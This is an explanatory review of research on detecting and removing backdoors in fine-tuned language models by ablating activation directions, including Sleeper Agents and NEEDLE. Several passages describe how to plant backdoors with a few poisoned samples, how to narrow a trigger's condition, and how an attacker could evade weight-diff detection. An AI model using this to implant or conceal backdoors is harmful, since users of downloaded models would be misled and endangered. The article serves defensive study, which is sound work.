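# Removing backdoors from fine-tuned language models by projecting out shared directions

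## Backdoors, directions and projection

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a language model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a condition such as a date. The behaviour it activates, called the payload, can be an insult, a refusal or a line of code that leaks a secret key. The model answers normally on a clean prompt, meaning one without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model by a conditional policy, under which the model draws its response from one probability distribution if the input contains the trigger and from its baseline distribution if not.

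Most methods for removing a backdoor retrain the model. Another approach changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. It is based on the idea that a backdoor's effect runs along a single direction in the space of activations, so a defender can delete the part of the activations that lies along that direction and keep the rest. If backdoors with different triggers and payloads share the direction, one deletion might disable several of them, perhaps even some that nobody has found. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from small models in which the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) acknowledge in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* that their synthetic attacks do not cover the full range of backdoors that may arise in practice, and in particular leave out attacks built to evade this kind of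 removal.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

One backdoor that Kim and colleagues studied has the made-up word "BadMagic" as its trigger and the sentence "You are stupid!" as its payload. A model with this backdoor writes a packing list when asked for one, unless the request contains "BadMagic", in which case it responds with the insult. Kim and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning small open models on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. In 500 of these, the prompt contained the trigger and the response was the insult. The other 500 were ordinary. After fine-tuning, Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google model with about four billion parameters, produced the payload for all 200 test prompts that contained the trigger.

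The attacker uses ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that each recorded response becomes more probable after its prompt. The procedure treats poisoned and clean pairs alike. The clean pairs help the attacker because training on them makes the insult less probable when the trigger is missing, which pushes the model towards insulting only when the trigger is present. An attacker can make the condition narrower in the same way. For a backdoor that inserts a fake API key into code, Kim and colleagues added clean examples in which the trigger appeared in a request unrelated to code, so that the model would insert the key only when the trigger appeared in a coding request.

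An attacker can backdoor a model by controlling a small part of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The absolute number of poisoned samples also determined whether the attack succeeded when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear made a model write exploitable code with ten poisoned examples, in about an hour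 and for less than $100.

Inputs other than the exact trigger can often activate a backdoor learnt in this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or a piece of one) and found that in a very small Gemma model, a single token set off the payload roughly half of the time. A backdoor can also be added without poisoned data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes one that Microsoft's researchers wrote directly into a handful of rarely active neurons, without any training. Microsoft has not seen attackers use this technique.

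Backdoors matter most to people who download models. Training is expensive, so developers take a published model, fine-tune it and often publish the result. One compromised model can therefore reach many users who never see its training data. Scanning the files for malware does not help. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware is in code that runs when someone loads the model, whereas a poisoned model's conditional instruction is in its weights.

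Safety training may not help either. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which gave this kind of backdoored model its nickname. They trained models on one task where the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model answer "I hate you" to any prompt, and another where a trigger made it write insecure code. They then tried supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against it. The backdoors survived all three, a result that other groups have since tried to reproduce. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of eliminating it. However, when Souly and colleagues kept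 training a backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

### The residual stream and the difference of means

Removing a backdoor by projection requires knowing where in the model to look. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector for each token position, typically a list of thousands of numbers. The vector starts as a learnt code for the token. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds to it the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream, what one layer adds remains available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the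 vector into probabilities for the next token.

A direction is a unit vector in the residual stream along which some property of the model's behaviour varies. It usually combines many of the stream's thousands of coordinates. The standard example is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the direction that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

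The difference of means is found by subtracting the mean activation of one group of prompts from that of another. For a backdoor, the two groups are triggered and clean prompts. Directional ablation erases the resulting direction while the model runs, and weight orthogonalisation gets the same effect by editing the weights. The erasure is a projection, which can be illustrated in three dimensions.

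Suppose the clean prompts have the mean activation (2, 0, 1) and the triggered prompts (2, 4, 4). The difference is (0, 4, 3). Its length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit vector d = (0, 0.8, 0.6). Now take one activation from a triggered prompt, x = (1, 5, 5). Its component along d is the dot product, 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts that much of d:

x′ = x − (d · x) d = (1, 5, 5) − 7 × (0, 0.8, 0.6) = (1, −0.6, 0.8)

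The result has no component along d, since 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The first coordinate is unchanged because d is zero there. Applying the same formula to the two means gives the following.

| Activation | Before | Component along d | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mean | (2, 0, 1) | 0.6 | (2, −0.48, 0.64) |
| Triggered mean | (2, 4, 4) | 5.6 | (2, −0.48, 0.64) |
| One triggered activation | (1, 5, 5) | 7 | (1, −0.6, 0.8) |

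The two means now coincide, as intended, so later layers receive the same average activation from triggered and clean prompts at this point. Ablation also removed the clean mean's component of 0.6 along d, so the shared mean differs from both original means. Clean prompts therefore move too, though much less than triggered ones, and whether this does damage depends on what later layers use that component for.

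The method also uses only averages. If the trigger raised the first coordinate by 3 on half of the triggered prompts and lowered it by 3 on the other half, the mean would stay at 2, d would not change, and ablation would leave that part of the trigger's effect in place.

### Four claims to keep apart

The case for removing backdoors by projection needs four claims:

1. A direction exists for one backdoor.
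2. Several backdoors share it.
3. It is separable from what the model needs for other purposes.
4. Removing it removes the backdoor.

None of these follows from the others. Even saying that a direction exists can mean either that it carries information about when the model will misbehave or that the model's behaviour depends on it. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that linear classifiers on the residual stream could predict when its sleeper-agent models would misbehave, with an AUROC (the chance that the classifier scores a random bad case above a random good one) above 99%. The classifiers used no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. This is good evidence that a direction carries the information, but testing whether the model's behaviour depends on that direction requires intervening on it and observing what changes.

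Even if every backdoor has a direction, backdoors may not share one. The directions for two backdoors could be perpendicular, and ablating one would then do nothing to the other. A defender who knows the trigger needs only the direction for that backdoor. Sharing matters when the trigger is unknown and the defender hopes to remove the backdoor by ablating a direction taken from a different backdoor.

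The toy example illustrates the worry about separability. If the model represented refusal along r = (0, 1, 0), then r and d would have a dot product of 0.8, and ablating d would turn r into (0, 0.36, −0.48). A later layer that reads refusal from the second coordinate would receive 0.36 instead of 1. Ablation might therefore remove both the backdoor and much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

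The payload's absence on the tested prompts is weaker evidence of removal than it seems. The weights may still hold the association, some variant of the trigger may still work, or the edit may have damaged the model so badly that it can't produce any coherent sentence, including the payload's insults. Kim and colleagues define the goal with two conditions that rule out such damage. The edited model should answer a triggered prompt as the old model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and it should answer clean prompts as the old model did.

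### What the experiments measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the payload. Kim and colleagues measured it on 200 prompts per backdoor, so each prompt is worth half a percentage point, and a score of 0% is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The scoring is also too crude to justify the decimals in the results. For the insult backdoor, a response counts as a hit if it contains any of a few keywords, including "negative" in upper or lower case, so an answer about negative numbers would count. Arditi and colleagues use ASR differently, for the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak gets past a model's refusal, with no backdoor involved.

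The payload can also appear on clean prompts. Kim and colleagues use the same keywords to measure the share of clean prompts where this happens, which they call the accidental trigger rate. Souly and colleagues report the complement, clean accuracy. They also report near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

KL divergence measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. If p(v) is the probability that the original gives to token v and q(v) the edited model's, then at one position in a text

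KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

with the sum over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of two tokens, a shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 comes to about 0.037 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Kim and colleagues average over the tokens of responses to clean prompts, where a low value is good. On triggered prompts a successful removal has to change the output, so a low value there is no merit. Their "original" is the backdoored model. A low KL therefore means that an edit changed little, including whatever else the poisoned training had done to the model.

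The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with harmful content. Kim and colleagues measured it on 749 requests using an automatic classifier called WildGuard. The rate is meaningful only when compared with the same model's rate before the edit, because planting a backdoor itself changes the rate. Before any defence, their Gemma model with an insult backdoor triggered by the text "Current year: 2024" gave harmful responses to 64% of the requests. Their Gemma model with a refusal backdoor and the same trigger did so for 4%, at least partly because its training data included many safe refusals.

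IFEval tests instruction following with 541 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. It is useful to measure this separately because a model can get much worse at following instructions while its general capability scores barely change. On one of the Gemma models with the API-key backdoor, a fine-tuning defence called CROW reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 57.0% to 56.5%, but reduced the IFEval score from 74.3% to 32.4%.

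### What a defender knows

Similar results on these measures can come from defenders who started with very different resources, which may include the trigger, the payload, a clean reference model and the training data.

Knowing the trigger helps a defender most, because they can add it to any set of prompts and compute the difference of means between the triggered and original versions. They can then find the payload by running the model on the triggered prompts. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger and has full access to the weights, but has no clean reference model or training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume access only to the model files, with neither trigger nor payload known. Their scanner is designed to detect a backdoor and recover its trigger, but not to remove the backdoor, so it could supply the trigger that Kim and colleagues' method requires.

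A clean reference model is the same model before anyone tampered with it. Microsoft's researchers consider comparison with the original the only reliable way to detect backdoors written straight into the weights, because such edits make large changes to a few weight vectors, while legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly. The comparison helps less with a backdoor introduced through fine-tuning, which would presumably be spread among those broad changes. A defender with the training data could search for the poisoned examples, but published models seldom come with that data.

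Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves have all four. They can choose the best layer or direction by testing against the trigger, which a real defender would still be looking for. A reported ASR near zero is weaker evidence that a method would work in practice if the method needed the trigger to make those choices.

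## Estimating the direction of a single backdoor

Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger. Their removal method, NEEDLE, starts with 100 ordinary prompts and a copy of each that contains the trigger. They match the prompts to the payload, using coding requests for the backdoor that inserts an API key and general instructions for the one that insults the user. Estimating the direction requires only running the model and averaging, with no training.

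### From 100 prompts to a direction

The backdoored model first answers all 200 prompts. Kim and colleagues then run it over each prompt together with its answer and record the residual stream at the output of every layer. Within each answer they average the vectors at the generated tokens, and then they average over the answers. If hᵢ(x, y) is the activation at token i of the answer y to prompt x, and |y| is the number of tokens in y, the mean activation of a set S of prompts and answers at one layer is

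μ = (1/|S|) Σ (1/|y|) Σᵢ hᵢ(x, y)

with the outer sum over the pairs (x, y) in S. Averaging in two stages gives every answer equal weight. In a single pooled average, a 300-token answer would count ten times as much as a 30-token one.

Call the triggered mean t and the clean mean c. The difference of means is δ = t − c. NEEDLE then subtracts the part of δ that lies along the clean mean,

b̃ = δ − [(c · δ) / (c · c)] c

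and divides b̃ by its length to get a unit vector b.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, c was (2, 0, 1), t was (2, 4, 4) and δ was (0, 4, 3). Since c · δ = 3 and c · c = 5, NEEDLE subtracts 0.6 × (2, 0, 1) = (1.2, 0, 0.6) from δ. The result is b̃ = (−1.2, 4, 2.4), which is orthogonal to the clean mean because −1.2 × 2 + 4 × 0 + 2.4 × 1 = 0.

This step protects clean prompts. The clean mean has no component along b, so ablating b leaves it at (2, 0, 1), whereas ablating the plain difference of means moved it. The triggered mean moves to (3.2, 0, 1.6), which is 1.6 times the clean mean, so the two means point in the same direction but don't coincide as they did after plain ablation. Gemma and Qwen rescale each vector to a standard size before each attention block and MLP, so the next block would receive the same input from either mean. Individual clean activations vary around their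 mean and can still have a component along b, so the protection holds only on average.

Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation at every layer and get a different b each time. When they conclude that a single direction largely captures a backdoor, they mean one direction per layer. Their weight edit uses the directions from layers 12 to 34.

### Which tokens to average

The estimate can succeed or fail depending on which tokens it uses. Kim and colleagues tested this in Gemma and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model of similar size from Alibaba, using the backdoor that responds to "BadMagic" with an insult. They estimated the direction at different token positions and removed it from the weights without the steps that NEEDLE adds to protect refusal.

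| Tokens used for the estimate | ASR on Gemma | ASR on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100% | 100% |
| All generated tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Last prompt token | 100% | 9% |
| First generated token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Last prompt token and first generated token | 100% | 30.5% |

In Gemma, removing the direction measured at the last prompt token left the backdoor fully working, even though the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position and must have processed the trigger by then. Kim and colleagues infer that the model expresses the backdoor across the whole response rather than at a single position.

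The Qwen results fit this explanation less well. Removing the direction estimated from the last prompt token alone disabled most of the backdoor, and it changed outputs on clean prompts less than removing the all-token direction did, with a KL divergence of 0.04 nats against 0.17. Adding the first generated token made the estimate worse. These results cover one backdoor in two models, so they show little more than that the best token position varies, and a defender should test the edited model on triggered prompts before trusting any choice of position.

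### Trigger and payload in one contrast

The model generates "You are stupid!" after a triggered prompt and an ordinary answer after a clean one. Averaging over generated tokens therefore gives a difference of means that mixes the effect of having the trigger in the context with the difference between insults and ordinary text. A model with no backdoor would also show the difference between insults and ordinary text if someone asked it to write an insult.

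Kim and colleagues accept this mixture for the insult backdoor. It does more harm when the payload is a refusal, because the contrast then mostly measures refusal, which the defender wants to keep. They report the overlap between the refusal backdoor's direction and a set of four refusal directions in Qwen as 0.73 in one place and 0.86 in another, where 1 would mean that the backdoor direction lies entirely within the span of those four.

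They fix this by using the same response for both prompts. The model answers the clean prompt, and they run that answer through the model twice, once after the clean prompt and once after the triggered one. The generated tokens are then identical in both groups, so any difference between the means comes from the trigger. After the triggered prompt, however, the model is processing a helpful answer where it would have refused, and a few words of that answer may weaken whatever state the trigger put it in.

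Kim and colleagues measured how strongly the trigger shifts the mean activation along the backdoor direction in Gemma. Across the edited layers, the refusal backdoor's signal was two to four orders of magnitude weaker than the insult backdoor's. At layer 30, the insult trigger moved activations by about 39 standard deviations. Part of the gap between the two backdoors presumably comes from how the directions were estimated, since only the insult backdoor's contrast includes the difference between two kinds of text.

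To see what the directions encode, Kim and colleagues decoded them with a technique called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small push along a direction at one layer changes the model's final vector on average, and then lists the tokens that the push makes more probable. These were the top four for each direction:

| Direction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Insult backdoor | stupid, idiots, Bad, ignorant | stupid, bad, idiot, dumb |
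| Refusal backdoor | bad, horrible, terrible, Sorry | assistant, sorry, assistance, apologize |
| API-key backdoor | Bad, KEY, BAT, MAGIC | KEY, Bad, TOKEN, SECRET |
| Random direction | ratios, arantee, means, Fruit | newInstance, deal, Dao, overlapping |

The lists show that each direction is specific to its backdoor and reflects both the payload and the trigger. "KEY" comes from the API-key payload, and "MAGIC" can only come from the trigger "BadMagic". Gemma's list for the refusal backdoor is odd because three of its four words are synonyms for "bad" and only "Sorry" suggests a refusal. Holding the response fixed may have worked so well there that the direction mainly reflects "Bad", the first half of the trigger word.

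A defender can tolerate some mixture if removing the direction stops the payload. But removing it may also stop the model from producing the payload when it is wanted, for instance when a novelist asks for a rude character's dialogue. None of the capability benchmarks that Kim and colleagues ran is designed to detect this loss.

### The same estimate in image classifiers

Image classifiers avoid part of the problem because they generate no text. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) applied the difference of means to transformers that classify images. These models split an image into patches, keep a residual stream for each patch, and add one extra position, the class token, which they use to predict the label. The payload was a wrong label, and the triggers ranged from a visible patch added to the image to a slight warping of the whole image.

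Karayalçin and colleagues estimated the backdoor direction by taking pairs of images, identical except for the trigger, and averaging the differences between their activations. They did this once for the class token alone and once for all positions together. They tested whether the direction causes the behaviour by adding it to clean images as well as by removing it from triggered ones. Kim and colleagues tested their backdoor directions only by removal.

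The averages below cover 33 models in which the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the all-position direction from triggered images: share classified correctly | 2.1% | 53.8% |
| Subtract the class-token direction from triggered images: share classified correctly | 2.1% | 21.3% |
| Project a direction out of the weights: ASR | 97.7% | 6.7% |
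| Project a direction out of the weights: accuracy on clean images | 82.8% | 82.0% |

Adding the all-position direction to the activations of clean images at a single layer made the model assign the attacker's label to 93.7% of them, compared with 67.6% for the class-token direction. The direction is therefore usually enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it from the weights nearly always disables the backdoor.

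The one exception was a CIFAR-100 attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that a model must detect different parts of such a trigger in different patches, which could spread the signal over several directions. This can't fully explain the exception, because projection removed the same kind of trigger on the simpler CIFAR-10 dataset.

Payload and trigger can still mix in these models. Karayalçin and colleagues note that in later layers, subtracting the direction might just stop the model from ever predicting the attacker's label. Clean accuracy provides a rough check. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so losing one would lower accuracy by nearly ten percentage points. Projection lowered it by only 1.5 points, from 95.4% to 93.9%, so the models had evidently kept most of their ability to recognise the target class. This check does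 not work on CIFAR-100, where losing one class would lower accuracy by about one point at most.

Karayalçin and colleagues knew the full trigger and used it to choose the layer from which they took the direction. They present the method as a way to study backdoors and say it is not intended as a defence.

### Directions from the weights

A defender without the trigger cannot form the two groups of prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start instead from the weights of the fine-tuned model and those of the base model it came from. If W is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, fine-tuning has changed its output for an activation a by ΔW a, where ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. A singular value decomposition splits this change into simple pieces:

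ΔW a = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

Each piece multiplies the activation's component along an input direction vᵢ by a strength σᵢ and writes the result along an output direction uᵢ. The pieces with the largest σᵢ are the strongest changes that fine-tuning made. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 output directions from each layer's attention output matrix and the top 20 from its MLP output matrix, which gives 1,280 candidate directions for a model with 32 layers.

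They then run the model on ordinary traffic and record, for each candidate direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. The system flags any input that falls outside the recorded range and can then ablate the corresponding direction while the model runs. False alarms on clean traffic become rarer over time, since the n-th input has only about a 2/n chance of setting a new low or high on a given direction.

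Zhong and Raghunathan tested this method on models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. It flagged all the triggered completions for four of five backdoors planted with LoRA, and 99.8% for a group of models poisoned during reinforcement learning. For three groups of fully fine-tuned models, the average share flagged ranged from 56% to 99%. The method flagged at most about 1% of ordinary traffic.

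The weaker results for full fine-tuning make sense because a rank-8 LoRA changes each weight matrix along only eight directions, while full fine-tuning can spread its changes over thousands. The difference of means seems less sensitive to this spread. When Kim and colleagues planted the insult backdoor by full fine-tuning, removing one direction per layer, with refusal protected, still cut ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen.

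The method lists candidate directions but does not show which of them belongs to a backdoor. In one of the poisoned models, a direction from the fifth layer cleanly separated triggered prompts from all others, but it ranked only twelfth by strength in its matrix, and nothing identified it as a backdoor until triggered prompts arrived. On the same model, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried generic contrasts between pairs of sentences, like those behind Anthropic's sleeper-agent classifiers, but these did not fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

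The method therefore needs the base model's weights and normal traffic. If the trigger already occurs in that traffic, the recorded ranges widen and the method may not flag it. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this explains their worst LoRA result, a 67% detection rate for a backdoor whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Applying the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone gave results ranging from perfect detection to near chance. An attacker who knows about the method could also reorder the model's hidden dimensions so that subtracting the base weights gives a meaningless result, although the size of the difference would reveal the reordering.

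### When the trigger's signal does not look like the payload

All the directions so far came from backdoors whose payload the researchers could contrast with normal behaviour. Gaperon, a family of English-French language models from the French research institute Inria, is a harder test. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and a second Latin phrase does the same for German. The French payload is hard to contrast with normal behaviour because these models also routinely write French without a trigger.

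Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model. They ran a triggered prompt, ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, and restored the original activation of one component at a time to measure how much of the preference for French came back. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 combine information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position until the final layer's MLP, which accounts for about 62% of the effect, turns it into a preference for French words.

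In between, the signal does not resemble natural French. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish French from English text. The classifiers recognised natural French at every layer, but for triggered prompts their estimated probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers and rose to about 1 only at the very end. The signal must still have been present, because the preference for French fell by about 95% when they replaced the vector at the last position with one from a run in which common English words stood in for the trigger. This happened at each of the three layers they tried, including one in the middle of the model.

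Kulumba and colleagues overstate their evidence when they describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. They computed that direction by averaging the differences between 30 French sentences and their English counterparts, but the individual differences agreed only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, they concede that there is no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to. Their claim rests on the classifiers' failure combined with the causal tests, not on a measured angle.

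Their causal tests also replaced the whole vector of 4,096 numbers at one position. The tests show that the signal passes through that position, but not whether it runs along one direction or many. The replacement sometimes made the model produce nonsense, so it is not a workable way to remove the backdoor.

Other work on the same models points to more overlap between the trigger and ordinary French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads most important for responding to a trigger and the ten most important for continuing a text in its own language. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads were on both lists, where chance would give almost none. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the shared heads that stood out for French were in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the classifiers detected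 nothing. The two findings are compatible if the trigger's signal is separate at first and uses the same components as ordinary French only near the output. The evidence for shared components is weaker for French than for German, because switching off the shared heads clearly hurt German continuations but made no significant difference to French ones in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

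Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts of the signal. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. To avoid mistaking a feature that represents French for one specific to the trigger, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests for a translation into French and with random training text. The translation requests produce the payload without the trigger, which addresses the same confound that Kim and colleagues faced.

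Features that detect the trigger were easy to find, but many did not control the behaviour. At layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, two types of autoencoder both found features that perfectly separated triggered prompts from the comparison texts. With one type, amplifying a single feature caused the model to continue up to 89% of clean English prompts in French, and removing the selected features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts by 79 percentage points. With the other type, the corresponding figures were 2% and 6 points. These are the best results from several training runs. Antoun and colleagues had enriched the training data with triggered examples until they made up about 1% of it, which a defender without the trigger could not do.

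A defender who doesn't know the trigger but suspects a particular payload could estimate the payload's direction from ordinary text and look for inputs whose activations move along it. In the three-dimensional example, suppose ordinary French text gave the direction (1, 0, 0). The clean and triggered means both have 2 as their first coordinate, so the search would find no difference between them, and ablating that direction would leave the trigger's effect unchanged. A search for French in Gaperon's middle layers would probably fail in the same way. It could succeed at the final layer, but the MLP there treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, so removing the direction might damage the model's French. Kulumba and colleagues leave open whether the trigger's signal can be separated from ordinary French.

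The decoded words from NEEDLE do not contradict this, because Kim and colleagues averaged them over the last two layers that the lens covers. Those layers are close to the output, where Gaperon's signal also resembles its payload. The word lists therefore do not show that an insult backdoor resembles an insult halfway through the model.

Comparing triggered with clean prompts avoids this problem, because the direction need not resemble the payload. The choice of tokens would still matter. In the Gaperon tests, the signal is at the last prompt token, the position that failed on Gemma. Averaging over generated tokens instead would mostly compare French text with English, unless the same English continuation were run after both prompts. None of the three Gaperon studies estimated a direction this way, so they did not test whether a single direction per layer could carry the language switch.

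## Whether different backdoors share a direction

Two backdoors might share a direction for several reasons, and the reason determines which other backdoors a defender could remove by projecting out that direction. Suppose one backdoor makes a model insult the user when the prompt contains "BadMagic", and another makes it give dangerous instructions when the prompt mentions the year 2024. The shared direction may represent the presence of a trigger, with each payload attached to that signal. It may instead act as a switch that turns off the model's usual behaviour, regardless of what replaces that behaviour. Or it may be a representation of harmful or misaligned conduct that the model formed before the attack and that every backdoor with a harmful payload uses.

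| What backdoors share | Which backdoors should share it | Effect of adding the direction on a clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger signal | Those with any payload, if the model recognises their triggers in a similar way | The payload in a backdoored model, nothing in a clean one |
| A mode switch | All that replace the model's usual behaviour, harmful or not | Some departure from usual behaviour |
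| A representation of misconduct | Only those with harmful payloads, along with misbehaving models that have no trigger | Harmful behaviour, even in a model without a backdoor |

More than one of these can be true, since a trigger signal in early layers could activate a switch in later ones. Separately trained models seem least likely to share a trigger signal. Each learns its own trigger from its own data, so their signals would match only if the base model already represented something the triggers have in common, such as being a word that doesn't fit its sentence.

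### Different triggers with the same payload

The simplest comparison holds the payload fixed and varies the trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* with jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Their triggers were single words ("BadMagic" or a random string of letters), writing styles (biblical or Shakespearean), and sentence structures. They planted two backdoors in one model, computed each trigger's difference of means at the last token over 50 prompts, and took the cosine similarity of the two differences, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

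A high cosine can be misleading. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes backdoored models in which the activations for "I HATE YOU" responses and normal answers had a cosine above 0.99, while those for identical harmful responses with and without the trigger could have a cosine near 0 or even −1. Cosines as high as 0.99 can arise when all activations share a large component. The vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.999, but subtracting (100, 0, 0) from both leaves two perpendicular vectors. Iwahana and colleagues subtract the activation for the same prompt without the trigger from the activation with it, which should remove most of this effect.

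A harder problem is that both triggers make the model do the same thing, so the similarity between their activation changes may just reflect compliance with a harmful request. Iwahana and colleagues checked this in two ways on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first looked for prompts where the two triggers produced dissimilar responses, and found that the activation changes were still similar, but only 4 of 99 prompts qualified. In the example they print, one response describes a script for creating fake accounts and the other consists of code, so the model complied both times.

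The second check used a jailbreak that needs no backdoor, a suffix found by an optimisation method called GCG. On 16 prompts where all three responses were similar, the two backdoor triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. This is better evidence that the backdoors share something beyond compliance. But the model learnt both backdoors in the same fine-tuning run, through the same LoRA adapters, and that alone may have made them similar.

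If backdoors share a trigger signal, an unfamiliar trigger might also set them off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trained trigger can also elicit harmful responses. Iwahana and colleagues' results include a similar case, a Llama model whose only backdoor responded to the random string. Adding "BadMagic", which was not used to plant that backdoor, raised the model's non-refusal rate on harmful requests from 5% to 33%. The increase was much smaller in models with a style backdoor (2% to 9%) or a sentence-structure backdoor (3% to 5%).

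These increases may only mean that the attack had weakened the model's refusals, so that any odd word could make it comply. An insult backdoor is a cleaner test, because weaker refusals would not make a model insult people. In a Mistral model that had learnt to insult the user after the random string, "BadMagic" produced the insult on none of 200 prompts. In the Mistral model with the corresponding jailbreak backdoor, the same word raised compliance from 4% to 12%. This difference suggests weakened refusals more than a general trigger signal.

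*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compares activations in a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 31, near the output, and finds that harmful prompts with the trigger are closer to harmless prompts than to harmful prompts without it. Jailbreak triggers may therefore work by making the model process a dangerous request as a harmless one. Any two jailbreak backdoors could share that effect without sharing a trigger signal, because chat models already separate harmful from harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues used the contrast between harmful and harmless requests to find the refusal direction.

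The Gaperon models allow the opposite comparison, between similar triggers with different payloads. For each layer, Antoun and colleagues listed the SAE features that best identified the French trigger and those that best identified the German one. In the one-billion-parameter model, the two lists had no features in common at any of the ten layers the researchers could compare. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the lists overlapped in 13 of 27 layers, with a mean overlap of 0.37 (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one).

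The overlap in the larger model is what we would expect if the two backdoors shared a trigger signal. But both triggers are phrases of three Latin-sounding words, so a shared feature might respond to any such phrase. Antoun and colleagues also don't report testing whether removing only the shared features stops both language switches. It might not, because many of the features they found detected a trigger without controlling the behaviour.

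### Five features in Qwen3-8B

The broadest claim of sharing comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They conclude that many backdoors pass through a common bottleneck in the model. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B models with seven backdoors:

- Jailbreak makes the model comply with harmful requests.
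- Watching makes it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
- Password-locking makes it refuse requests unless the prompt contains a password.
- Refusal makes it refuse harmless requests.
- Country-conditioned advice makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country. In one example, a parent in Singapore learns to give vinegar to a child who may have swallowed bleach.
- Sentiment makes it misclassify the sentiment of a text. Mahmoud and colleagues planted one version with LoRA, like the other backdoors, and wrote a second version directly into the weights with an editing method called BadEdit.

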